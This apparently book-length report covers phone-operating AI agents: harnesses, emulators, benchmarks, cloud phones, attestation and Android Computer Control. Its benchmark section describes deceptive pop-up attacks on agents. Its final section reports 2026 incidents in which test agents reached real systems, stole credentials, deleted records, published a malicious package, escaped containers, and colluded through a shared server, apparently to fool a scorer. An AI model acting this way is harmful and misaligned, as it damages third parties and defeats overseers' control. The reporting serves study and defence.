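3. The harness checks that this point is on the screen and runs `adb shell input tap 540 1200`. Android handles the command much like the touch of a finger.
4. The app saves the contact and shows another screen. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the next step begins.

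Freestyle recommends giving the model only five actions: take a screenshot, tap, swipe, type and press a key. With unrestricted adb, the model could also install apps and run shell commands on the phone. The short list prevents this, but the model can still delete every photo in the gallery by tapping.

Typing is less reliable than tapping. The adb command for text works best with short, unaccented English, and the keyboard may not be ready when the text arrives. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose harness reads a field back after typing in it and reports its contents to the model. The text was wrong in 14 of 387 checks, and the agent then entered it correctly in only two of those cases.

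Some adb commands let an agent skip screens. *MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 88 shortcuts, such as one that opens a shopping app's cart directly. With them, one agent's success rate rose from 35.2 to 63.3 percent. It also needed about 39 percent fewer steps on the tasks it completed, which gave it fewer chances to tap the wrong thing.

### The same start for every run

If an agent deletes a contact in one test, the next test may fail because the contact is missing. Zhao and colleagues therefore restore the phone from a snapshot after each of their 139 tasks. They also use dedicated test accounts, because the tasks use 11 real apps, including Amazon's, and a snapshot can't undo an order.

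*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents learn from experience. It gives an agent up to three attempts at each of 128 tasks in 26 apps. After a failure, its software resets the phone from a snapshot but keeps the agent's notes, which it stores separately. The next attempt starts on an identical phone, so any improvement comes from the notes or from chance. Explicit long-term memory improved learning between attempts by 21.9 percentage points.

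AndroidWorld resets apps with less overhead by copying each app's files before a task and restoring them afterward, without restarting the phone. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't restore data an app holds in memory or on its company's servers.

It can also miss files outside the copied folders. Some AndroidWorld tasks clear the phone's storage, which deletes the offline map that a navigation app needs. Favreau and colleagues found that about 55 of their 72 results for that app on cloud emulators came after such a deletion. In those runs the agent had to notice that the map was missing and download it again, so the test's difficulty depended partly on which task had run before.

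Researchers save time by running many phones at once. Each emulator on a computer listens on its own port, a number that identifies a network connection point. adb uses this number in the phone's name, so the first phone is usually `emulator-5554` and the second `emulator-5556`. The harness puts the right name in every command so that a tap meant for one phone doesn't land on another. Liu and colleagues use separate ports to test several agents at the same time. The ports only direct the commands. The phones' files and memory stay separate because each phone is its own virtual machine.

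### A virtual phone inside a virtual machine

A phone agent that has to keep working while the user's laptop is asleep needs its emulator to run in the cloud. Most cloud machines are virtual, so the emulator runs as one virtual machine inside another.

Running the inner virtual machine at a reasonable speed requires *nested virtualization*. The cloud provider's hypervisor must expose the processor's virtualization features inside the rented machine so that KVM can work there too. If the provider doesn't allow this, the emulator has to imitate the processor in software. Freestyle runs the emulator's own check for this support before creating a phone.

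Snapshots of the outer machine are also less reliable. Freestyle warns against taking one while the emulator is running, because after a restore adb may list the phone as offline and be unable to control it. This is probably because the snapshot has to capture the running phone, the hypervisor underneath it and their connection to adb in a consistent state. Saving an ordinary program is simpler because it involves only one kernel.

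The solution is to start Android once, let it finish setting itself up, shut it down properly and then take the snapshot. Every new cloud machine then gets a phone that doesn't need the long download and first set-up, though it still takes about a minute to boot.

So when an agent has to wait hours for its user to answer, the provider can't safely pause the cloud machine with the phone still running, although E2B does this with ordinary programs. If the provider shuts the phone down first, saved contacts and photos survive on the user-data disk, but a half-completed form is probably lost. The emulator can also save snapshots of the phone, which some benchmarks use to reset it. These are separate from snapshots of the whole cloud machine.

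### AndroidWorld and the claim of 100 percent

Google researchers released AndroidWorld in 2024. It has 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as copying expenses from a note or deleting duplicate entries. Most tasks get new names, dates or other details each time they run, so an agent can't memorise the answers. A program checks the phone's state, for example by looking for the new expense in the app's database. People complete about 80 percent of the tasks.

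Agents passed that level quickly. V-Droid, an agent published in early 2025, solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, and the company AGI, Inc. reported 97.4 percent that October. By November 2026, AndroidWorld's public leaderboard listed five systems at 100 percent. Their developers reported these scores themselves, each from one attempt per task.

Favreau and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Minitap, tested the company's own agent more carefully. It divides the work among five language-model roles, which plan, track progress, check the phone's state, decide what to do, and turn decisions into commands. In an earlier version, replacing the deciding model with a small, cheap one cut the success rate on the tasks tested from 79.4 to 10.0 percent, while replacing all the others made no significant difference.

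The team froze the agent's code and ran every task three times, with random details chosen in advance and never used during development. AndroidWorld's official program checked whether each run had succeeded. The 100 percent means that the agent completed every task *at least once in three runs*. It completed 94.0 percent of the tasks all three times and succeeded in 98.0 percent of runs overall, failing 7 of 348, each on a different task.

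People want an agent to succeed on the first try, so 98.0 percent is the more useful figure. It is still impressive, and it is better evidence than the leaderboard's single attempts because it comes from repeated runs.

The more serious limitation is that the team had improved the agent over 27 rounds on the same 116 kinds of task used in the final test, where only the details were new. Some of the agent's rules also apply only when a request has certain wording. AndroidWorld scores rose from 83.2 to 98.0 percent over this period. On a second set of tasks, which the team had not used in development, success rose from 64.1 to about 71 percent, and the margin of error just included no improvement. Some of the changes therefore probably suit AndroidWorld better than phones in general, although the second set consists of short web exercises and doesn't represent everyday phone use well either.

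#### Why one kind of phone was not enough

Google designed AndroidWorld for the standard ("stock") Android emulator. Favreau and colleagues ran only one stock emulator at a time but up to 27 emulators in Minitap's cloud, so they ran tasks in the cloud whenever they could. They ran the rest on the stock emulator or one of six real Pixel 7 phones.

| Where the task ran | Tasks | Why it ran there |
|---|---|---|
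| Cloud emulators | 87 | These tasks worked without special hardware |
| Pixel 7 phones | 16 | Eleven needed a clock the tester could set, and five needed real Bluetooth |
| Stock emulator | 13 | These needed text messages, a camera, particular apps or information missing from the cloud version |

The cloud emulators had no phone network or Bluetooth, and the team couldn't change the emulators' clocks. A task about "next Tuesday" needs the phone to show the date that AndroidWorld expects, so the team ran it on a real phone. The real phones had no SIM cards, so the team ran tasks with text messages on the stock emulator, which simulates a modem.

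Other tasks moved because of how AndroidWorld checks them. One check reads the hint text in an empty form field, which the cloud set-up couldn't supply. Another requires two screen elements labelled "Stopwatch", but the cloud emulator's clock app has only one, so no agent could have passed.

The team also had no root access (full administrator control) on the cloud emulators and real phones. Android normally prevents one app from reading another's private files, but AndroidWorld's checking program has to read them. The team therefore signed most of the test apps with its own digital key, so that a helper app with the same key could open their files. Stock emulators don't need this workaround because they give the tester root access, which is one reason researchers find them convenient.

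The agent succeeded in 99.2 percent of runs on the cloud emulators and 93.8 percent on the real phones. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't show that real phones are harder. The study also can't show how well the agent would work on a person's own phone, with its old messages and unexpected notifications.

### Attacking an agent without harming anyone

An emulator is a good place to test how an agent responds to deception. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 110 test cases with 14 apps on emulated phones. In 75 of them, a misleading pop-up window or text message appears while the agent is working. In another 24, the user's request is harmful, and the agent should refuse it. The remaining 11 test whether the agent mishandles sensitive information already on the phone.

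The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, as well as UI-TARS, a family of models trained to operate screens. They used another language model to judge from the record of each run whether the attack had succeeded.

A weak agent can look safe because it fails before it reaches the attack. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the vulnerability rate without the cases in which the agent failed for unrelated reasons. GPT-5 failed 37 cases this way. Attacks fully or partly succeeded in 12 of the remaining 73, a vulnerability rate of 16.4 percent.

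| Model | Tasks completed, of 110 | Attacks that fully or partly succeeded | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 12 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 36 | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 42 | 29 | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 45 | 54.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 43 | 55.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 29 | 36 | 56.3% |

GPT-5 was the most capable model and the hardest to deceive. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed nearly as many tasks but was more than twice as vulnerable, so capability alone didn't protect an agent. Switching to a different harness raised Qwen's rate to 52.6 percent and lowered GPT-4o's to 50.0 percent.

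Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are weak evidence of how well current agents perform. Small differences between the models may not be meaningful either, because language models make mistakes as judges. Wu and colleagues checked another model's verdicts on 118 runs on a real phone and found 12 errors.

Nobody lost money or data in these tests, partly because they ran in an emulator. Chen and colleagues also used made-up passwords and contacts, and the buttons for sending or submitting did nothing.

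### Replacing the emulator with a web page

Training an agent takes far more runs than testing one. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries the same task many times, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful choices more likely. Every attempt must start with the phone in the same state, and an emulated phone uses a lot of memory.

Wu and colleagues built MobileGym to avoid this overhead. It is a web page that looks and behaves like an Android phone but has no Android kernel underneath, and it imitates 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps. The agent still receives screenshots and chooses taps, much as it would with an emulator.

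| | AndroidWorld's emulator | MobileGym |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for each phone | About 4.5 GB | About 400 MB |
| Disk space | About 20 GB | About 50 MB |
| Start-up time | About 78 seconds | About 3 seconds |

The comparison somewhat favors MobileGym. The team timed the emulator without KVM, and it usually runs faster with it. The 50 MB figure also excludes pictures and other app content, which bring the full version to about 1.5 GB. The memory saving matters most because it determines how many phones fit on a server.

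One server ran 256 copies of MobileGym at once with about 100 GB of memory, and finished a test of 256 tasks in around six minutes. Running 256 emulators would take about 1,150 GB, at 4.5 GB each. The developers of another phone agent, MAI-UI, ran 512 emulators on ten servers with a combined 3,840 GB of memory.

#### Seeing what else the agent changed

MobileGym stores the phone's whole changeable state as structured text. A researcher can save that state, copy it to a hundred other phones or restore it in milliseconds. Comparing the text before and after a task shows every change the agent made, including unrequested ones.

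A test that checks only the requested result can miss such changes. An agent might add the right event to a calendar but also send somebody a message by mistake. Across nine models, between 4.7 and 14.5 percent of runs changed something unrelated to the task. Qwen3.6-Plus completed more tasks than any of the smaller models but also had the highest rate of unwanted changes. The rate of unwanted changes may matter as much as the success rate to someone deciding whether to let an agent use their phone.

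MobileGym also makes it safe to test actions that would be irreversible on a real phone. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 64.3 percent of its simulated payment attempts. Wu and colleagues inspected the runs with payments, large transfers and account deletions and found no sign that any model had refused.

#### What the simulation leaves out

A simulated phone is useful for training only if the skills carry over to a real one. Wu and colleagues trained a small model in MobileGym, which raised its success rate there from 9.4 to 22.2 percent on 256 tasks. When they tested 59 of those tasks on a real Redmi phone, the model's success rate was 32.2 percent before training and 72.9 percent after. This gain was almost as large as the gain on the same 59 tasks in simulation.

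The researchers chose those 59 tasks from ones that the model could already do or had improved on in MobileGym, to test whether its gains would survive on a real phone. The result is good evidence that they did, though only for one phone and one model. It doesn't mean that the agent could do 73 percent of what people ask of their phones. On 15 tasks that it had rarely or never completed in the simulation, it failed every time on the real phone.

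The imitations also cover only the main uses of each app and differ from the originals in layout, animations and some icons. More importantly, the companies' servers are missing, so MobileGym doesn't reproduce live recommendations, sudden delays or a bank's fraud checks unless a researcher writes them into the simulation. An agent could therefore learn to make a payment perfectly in MobileGym, but the real bank might still block it, or the bank's app might not run on an emulated phone at all.

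## Cloud phones and the apps that refuse them

A cloud phone is an Android system that runs in a data centre. The user controls it remotely, usually through an app that shows the phone's screen and sends back taps. It seems well suited to an agent because it stays on all day and holds only the personal data the user puts there. But many apps won't run on a cloud phone, or will run and then block the account, and their developers have good reasons.

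### Sixty phones on one server

*X-OmniClaw Technical Report* (Ren, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) lists three Chinese services as examples of cloud services where phone agents run: Alibaba's Wuying, RedFinger and Tencent Cloud Phone. RedFinger started in 2019, claims more than 10 million users and charges $10 to $30 a month for each phone, according to Group-IB, a security company that sells fraud-detection software.

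The price is low partly because many phones share one server. Alibaba Cloud divides a physical server into several cloud phones that use the same processors, storage and network. Huawei Cloud's *Cloud Phone Host* gives a maximum of 60 phones per server, and Canonical's *Anbox Cloud documentation* gives 100 for Canonical's software.

Huawei Cloud's *Cloud Phone Host Service Overview* (2025) describes a server with Arm processors, the family that nearly all phones use, so it can run phone apps without translating their instructions. Each Android system runs in a container on the server's operating system, so all 60 share one kernel, unlike emulated phones. A flaw in that kernel could expose them all. Canonical also offers full virtual machines.

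A cloud phone normally keeps the data on its disk, so installed apps stay installed and the user should stay logged in until an app ends the session. Huawei Cloud attaches separate disks to one type of server that has none of its own, so that the phones' data persists. According to Alibaba Cloud, a Wuying administrator can choose apps to preinstall on a whole group of phones, all of which run Android 12. Google released that version in 2021.

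Some cloud phones are physical hardware rather than containers. Group-IB also describes boxes that hold up to 20 phone circuit boards, all running at once. These are real phones without the screen and battery, so they may be harder for an app to tell from an ordinary handset.

### A phone and a computer for AutoGLM

The Chinese AI company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, launched AutoGLM 2.0 on August 20, 2025. In *China's Zhipu Unveils World's First Mobile Agent, Turning Phones Into AI Assistants*, Xu (2025) describes a user who asks the agent for 20 bubble teas from the nearest shop with a discount coupon. The agent gets past the adverts, chooses the drinks, sets the quantity and applies the coupon. It stops at the payment page, where the user confirms the order.

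Gong (2025) reports in *From Mobile Phones to AI Assistants* that Zhipu gives its AutoGLM agent dedicated phones and computers in the cloud, so the agent does not run on the user's handset. Earlier phone agents often took over the user's screen and processor, but an AutoGLM user can play a game while the agent places an order.

AutoGLM's developers also moved the agent to a cloud phone because they didn't want it to act "recklessly on a user's real phone or personal WeChat", according to the project page. They say that people can replay and audit every action there or step in, and that truly sensitive data stays isolated.

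Isolation protects photos and chats that never reach the cloud phone, but it protects accounts much less. According to AI Agent Index's *AutoGLM*, a catalogue entry describing the product in late 2025, users can take over the agent's cloud computer to type in a password. After that, the account is as exposed as one that a dot has signed in to. The index found no published description of how Zhipu isolates these machines.

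### How an app judges the phone it is on

The simplest check is *emulator detection*, in which an app examines the hardware and software around it. An ordinary emulator runs on a PC, so it may report a processor or graphics chip that no phone contains, or lack a camera. Group-IB says that large platforms came to detect 95 percent or more of common emulators, but doesn't explain how this was measured. Cloud phones on Arm servers show fewer of these signs, and Group-IB considers them significantly harder to detect.

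An app can examine only what the system reports to it, and a modified system can report something false. *Device attestation* gets around this problem by asking for proof from a party that the app's developer already trusts. On most Android phones outside China, that party is Google, and the service is called Play Integrity. When a customer presses "Place order", it works roughly like this:

1. The shopping app asks Google Play, on the phone, for an integrity token. It includes a fingerprint of the order, so that nobody can reuse the token for a different order.
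2. Google Play gathers evidence about the device. On recent phones this includes a statement signed with a key inside the phone's secure hardware, which shows whether the phone started with its maker's own, unmodified software.
3. Google's servers assess the evidence and return an encrypted token, which the app can neither read nor change.
4. The app sends the token to the shop's server along with the order.
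5. The shop's server has the token decrypted through Google and reads the verdict. It covers whether the app is the version that Google Play distributes, whether the customer got it from there, and how far Google trusts the device.
6. The shop decides what to do. It might accept the order, ask for a code by text message or refuse.

An Android system in a container on a server lacks a phone maker's signing key, so it would not normally get the verdict a genuine phone gets. Group-IB reports that cloud phones often present valid integrity signals anyway, but it does not name the service that issued them. An app's developer can also choose to accept a weaker verdict, since Google supplies the verdict but does not enforce it.

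Play Integrity checks the phone and the app, but not whether a person or an agent is tapping. An agent on its user's own phone passes as easily as the user does, while the same agent on a separate virtual phone may fail. The check therefore gives developers a reason to run agents on the phone that holds the user's photos, messages and bank app. AutoGLM's developers wanted to keep their agent off the user's own phone.

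The third obstacle is *risk scoring*, in which a company checks both the account and the device to judge whether a login fits what it knows about the customer. For example, a customer who has used one phone in Leeds for three years might suddenly log in from a new phone in a data centre. On Huawei's service, every phone on a server also shares one public internet address, so a shop could see 60 customers connecting from the same address. The company may respond with a captcha (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs), a demand to log in again or a temporary block. These responses can come days after the app has installed and opened normally, which makes them harder to plan for than an outright refusal.

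Some apps still work on cloud phones. Zhipu says that AutoGLM 2.0 can operate dozens of popular ones, including the delivery service Meituan and the retailer JD.com.

### Why Xiaomi trains its agent on real phones

The phone maker Xiaomi ran into these checks while developing its own agent. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which the company's SeerRay team published in June, says that emulator detection keeps many commercial apps from running reliably on emulators. The team also wanted its agent to learn from the interruptions that real users meet, such as expired logins and payment checks, which emulators rarely reproduce.

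The team therefore made physical devices its main environment. It has hundreds of phones from nearly ten brands and dozens of tablets, and the phones cover the 100 most heavily used apps. It also uses hundreds of virtual Android systems for apps that work on them and for experiments in which every run must start from exactly the same state.

A real phone may go offline, lose a login or trigger an app's fraud controls at any time, so a central program can't assign tasks and assume that they will run. Instead, each idle phone reports its condition and requests a task that suits it. If an app requires a new login or a verification, a member of staff opens the phone's screen in a browser and completes it by hand.

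The agent learned from about 5,000 examples of 14 kinds of interruption. It closes an advert and carries on, but it stops at a captcha and returns control to the user. This is right, because a captcha is meant to check whether a person is there.

To test the agent, the team wrote a benchmark called RealMobile, with 100 tasks in 14 live apps on physical phones. In one of them, the agent has to compare the price of a phone in two shops and put the cheaper one in the cart. It receives partial credit for each step, but scores zero if it does something irrecoverable, such as sending a message to the wrong person. The report compares the results with AndroidWorld, which runs on emulators:

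| Model | AndroidWorld | RealMobile |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 77.6% | 21.0% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | 33.0% |
| Seed 1.8 | 70.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reported | 85.0% |

A good score on AndroidWorld doesn't guarantee a good one on RealMobile. MAI-UI-8B and Seed 1.8 did equally well on the emulator, yet Seed 1.8 completed about twice as many tasks on real phones.

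The team concludes that training on emulators and public benchmarks transfers poorly to real use. The table only partly supports this. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the gap between the columns reflects both the use of real phones and harder requests, more than half of which involve several apps. Xiaomi's team also wrote RealMobile and built the only model in the table that trained on Xiaomi's pool of phones. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that model by 13 points. The main results don't include a version of Xiaomi's model trained on emulators alone, which would have settled the question. Xiaomi itself used hundreds of emulators alongside the physical phones in its last stage of training.

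The evidence that apps refuse emulators is stronger because the team could have avoided the expense of hundreds of handsets if virtual phones had worked. The evidence is less direct for commercial cloud phones, because the report includes no tests of them.

RealMobile also shows why an agent's access to a real phone is a concern. Sixteen of its tasks, including "Delete my Weibo account", test whether the agent respects limits and notices when it should stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate on these tasks, at 62.5 percent, while Xiaomi-GUI-0 succeeded in 43.8 percent. Nobody lost anything, because the researchers had logged in to test accounts and ended every payment task at the final confirmation page.

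#### Renting a physical phone

A user could rent a real phone in a data centre and let the agent use it. App developers already rent phones this way for testing, through services such as AWS Device Farm. An unmodified real phone has the hardware that emulator detection checks for and the key required for attestation.

It is still a new device in an unfamiliar place, so it does not lower the account's risk score. It also costs more, because each customer needs their own electronics instead of a sixtieth of a server. Unlike a virtual phone, it cannot be copied or restored to a snapshot. Xiaomi's experience suggests that somebody would also have to look after it.

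### What the apps are protecting

Group-IB's 2026 report on cloud phones explains why companies block them even though this turns away honest customers. People first ran many social media accounts from one phone to sell fake likes and followers, and the platforms responded by limiting the number of accounts on a device. Sellers then turned to emulators, racks of real phones and finally cloud phones, which they could rent without buying any hardware.

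Banks became a target later, and many now tie a customer's account to a particular phone so that a thief who has only the password can't move the money. They also watch for accounts that pass from one device to another, because criminals often buy other people's accounts to receive stolen money.

According to Group-IB, criminals now sell such accounts together with access to the cloud phone on which somebody verified them. The phone keeps its identity when it changes hands, so the bank sees the same device even though a different person is using it. The persistence that lets an agent resume yesterday's task also makes this trade possible. Some of the original account holders are victims who followed instructions from a caller posing as a bank employee.

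How much money this costs is uncertain. Group-IB estimates total losses of $150,000 in Uzbekistan, based on the number of active cloud phones its software detected. That is modest for a country of more than 35 million people, and Group-IB profits if banks worry about the problem. The mechanism is plausible even if the losses are small, though, and a bank that has to compensate victims doesn't need many cases to start blocking suspicious devices.

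An honest agent's cloud phone looks much like a fraudster's. Group-IB recommends paying attention to new accounts on devices with few ordinary apps, and it treats a battery that is always full or a phone that never moves as suspicious. A cloud phone that someone rented last week to order groceries fits this description fairly well. AutoGLM's developers even list batch-processing likes and comments on a cloud phone among the jobs they want their agent to do, which is close to the business that the fraud grew out of.

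The AI Agent Index found that AutoGLM added nothing to its requests to identify itself and seemed to use the screen as a person would. If agents did identify themselves, a shop could set rules for them, such as a spending limit or a confirmation by the account holder, instead of guessing from the hardware. But it could also block them all, and a shop that earns money from adverts might well want to. Developers therefore have little reason to be the first to identify their agents.

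### Android Computer Control

The alternative is to run the agent on the user's own phone, where the apps already work. Google has built a framework for this into Android. *Android Computer Control*, from Android Developers, describes how an assistant can operate other apps in the background while the user does something else.

Only an assistant that the phone's maker has preinstalled can use the framework, because it requires a privileged permission called `ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL`. An agent that the user downloads later doesn't qualify. A session then goes as follows:

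1. The assistant requests a session and names the apps it wants to operate, up to six. Android allows only one active session at a time.
2. Android itself, rather than the assistant, shows a dialog in which the user allows or refuses the automation of those apps.
3. Android opens the apps on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software. The assistant takes pictures of this screen and sends taps, swipes and text to it. It works through the apps one after another.
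4. The assistant can hand control to the user, for instance to confirm a purchase, and the user can also ask to take over.

The apps' developers don't have to change anything.

The virtual display separates the agent's work from the user's screen, so the agent's taps don't land in a message the user is reading. The limit of six named apps also confines the session to some extent, because an assistant with permission to operate only a supermarket's app shouldn't open the photo gallery.

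Little else is separate. The apps run with their existing data and logins, which is the purpose of the design, so an agent in the supermarket's app can change the saved address or cancel last week's order. There is no disposable copy to delete afterwards. The work uses the phone's battery and stops when the battery runs out. The system dialog covers which apps the assistant may use, not each action it takes in them. The guide says the assistant can hand over to the user before a transaction, but does not require it to. A user who wants to approve every purchase therefore depends on the assistant's maker or the shop to ask for confirmation.

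This is a weaker boundary than a virtual machine on a laptop, but it is much better than giving an agent unrestricted control of the phone. Most people would also understand a request to operate one named app more easily than a choice of folders to share.

### Oppo's argument for the handset

Ren and colleagues at Oppo, another Chinese phone maker, go further in arguing for running agents on the handset. They built X-OmniClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own Android phone. They argue that an agent on a cloud phone can't use the real phone's camera, sensors and settings or the private data stored on it, and that the user has to maintain a separate identity in the cloud.

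Their demonstrations show what an agent gains from working on the user's own phone. A user points the camera at a bottle and asks what it costs on Taobao, a shopping app. The agent recognises the product, opens Taobao to a search for it, scrolls through the results and reads out prices. In another demonstration, it finds all the user's photos of parrots and puts them into a video-editing app. An agent on a cloud phone could do either task only after the user uploaded the pictures.

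The agent can use Android's alarm system to wake the phone from standby for a scheduled task, but it can't wake a phone that is switched off. It also goes through new photos when the phone is idle.

X-OmniClaw runs only partly on the phone. Its control program and some of its screen recognition run there, but a language model in the cloud does the harder reasoning. To make the photo gallery searchable, the agent has a model describe each picture in words. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that using a cloud model for this is risky because the pictures have to leave the phone, and they name a move to on-device models as the next step. The agent filters sensitive details out of each description before saving it, but this doesn't protect pictures it has already uploaded. Users can switch the gallery feature off.

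Oppo complains that a cloud phone has no access to private data, but AutoGLM's developers count this as its main advantage. Which view is right depends on the task. An agent needs the user's data to handle a request about their own photos, but not to order 20 bubble teas. Ren and colleagues report demonstrations but no success rates, so readers can't tell whether the extra context makes the agent more reliable or just gives it more chances to make mistakes.

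### One grocery order, two phones

Jonas buys nearly the same groceries every week. On Thursday evening he asks his agent to reorder last week's shopping for Friday morning, with two litres of milk. The agent could be an assistant that uses Computer Control on his own phone, or one that works on a cloud phone.

On the user's own phone, the supermarket's app is already logged in to his account and has last week's order in its history. On the cloud phone, he has to take over from the agent once to log in. The cloud phone is a new device to the supermarket, which will probably send a code to his real phone and may refuse the new device altogether.

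Jonas's handset is in his kitchen, but the cloud phone may be in a data centre 500 km away, so the app may start by offering him a branch near the data centre. The agent can instead select the home address saved in his account. The difference in location would matter far more if he had asked for a taxi from wherever he was standing.

**Payment.** The assistant on the handset can open the payment page for Jonas, and he can confirm with his fingerprint. AutoGLM also stops at the payment page, and he would confirm from his own device. If his bank requires him to approve the payment in its own app, that app is on the handset, where it works. Installing it on the cloud phone would be a bad idea even if the bank allowed it.

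If Jonas's phone battery dies at nine o'clock, Computer Control stops and leaves the basket as it was. The agent on the cloud phone can still fill the basket and reach the payment page, but then it has to wait for him. The Friday morning slot may be gone by the time he has charged his phone. The agent could finish alone only if he had let it pay without asking.

The shop sells milk in single litres and in packs of six. The agent chooses two packs by mistake, and Jonas, who is tired, confirms 12 litres. Whichever phone the agent used, resetting it can't undo the order, just as a reset couldn't undo Ana's emails. Jonas has to cancel the order in the app before the shop packs it.

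| | Computer Control on the handset | Agent on a cloud phone |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Already done | New device, which the shop may refuse |
| Location | The phone's real position | The data centre's, unless the agent selects his address |
| Payment | Jonas confirms on the same phone | Jonas confirms from his own device |
| Phone switched off | Work stops | Work continues as far as the payment page |
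| Wrong order | He has to cancel it with the shop | He has to cancel it with the shop |
| What else the agent could damage | His data in the apps he allowed | Accounts he logged in to on the cloud phone |

The handset is the better choice for this order. It already has everything the agent needs, and the cloud phone's ability to keep working matters little when the task takes a few minutes and ends with a question for Jonas.

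A cloud phone would be better for a longer wait. If every Friday slot had gone, an agent could check for a cancellation every ten minutes from eleven at night until seven in the morning, which is 48 checks. On the handset, this would use the battery and could occupy the only Computer Control session all night. A cloud phone could do it easily, using a supermarket account with no saved card, and message Jonas when it found a slot. However, the supermarket's fraud software would probably flag a device in a data centre that opened the same page every ten minutes all night.

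## Test environments that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing on supposedly isolated machines had broken into real organisations' systems. Most of the tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many such evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

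Developers run these evaluations without the filters that block hacking in their released products, to measure the most a model can do. The isolation therefore has to contain an agent whose task is to break into systems, often over thousands of runs.

### A connection left open by mistake

Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, supplied Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta with the test environments that reached real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes three cases. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

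In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and took credentials from it. The model also got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third case, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

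In each of these cases, the agents used a connection that was already open. No virtual machine or container failed, so a stronger hypervisor would have made no difference.

Anthropic found the three cases by searching 141,006 test runs, but the search missed a fourth, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for outside investigators. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January, also from an environment that should have been offline. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training, and found no other case as serious.

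The Office of Representative Casar criticised Anthropic for missing the earliest of the first three incidents for about three months, and saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. The January case strengthens this criticism because it went unnoticed for about seven months.

OpenAI had a similar case in a test at Irregular, according to its account quoted in Willison (2026). The fictional target's name again matched a real web address, the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model exploited the real website.

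Meta's case involved Muse Spark 1.1, a model from the family behind its Muse assistant. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, and that it had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source as saying that the model also changed that company's internal systems. In its statement, Meta blamed the internet connection but did not say what kind of machine the model was running on. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that the incident raised fundamental questions about Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and its rules for testing models with reduced safeguards.

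Irregular has published its own account, in which it says it "unintentionally" gave the models internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence that its customers' systems were breached. A professor interviewed by The Record pointed out that this statement covers only the AI developers, not the organisations their models attacked.

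### A limit weaker than believed

OpenAI's largest incident happened on its own infrastructure, where it had blocked direct internet access. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, each agent worked in its own container. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download packages from an internal server. All the containers shared this server, which could connect to the internet.

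From July 8, agents used previously unknown flaws in the package server to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that other people had left exposed online and used them to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to one of the site's computing clusters.

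OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the package server. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's response.

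Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The container boundary failed in some runs. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and control the machine beneath it, then spread through part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Containers share a kernel with the machine they run on, so a kernel flaw can let an agent escape. OpenAI describes no escape through a hypervisor.

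Better containers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, however. OpenAI had blocked direct access to the internet, but agents could still reach it through the package server without breaking out of a container. They were already doing so on July 8, before either of them took over its virtual machine.

The problem also occurred outside hacking tests. In May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get online through the package server, but by May 26 other agents had succeeded.

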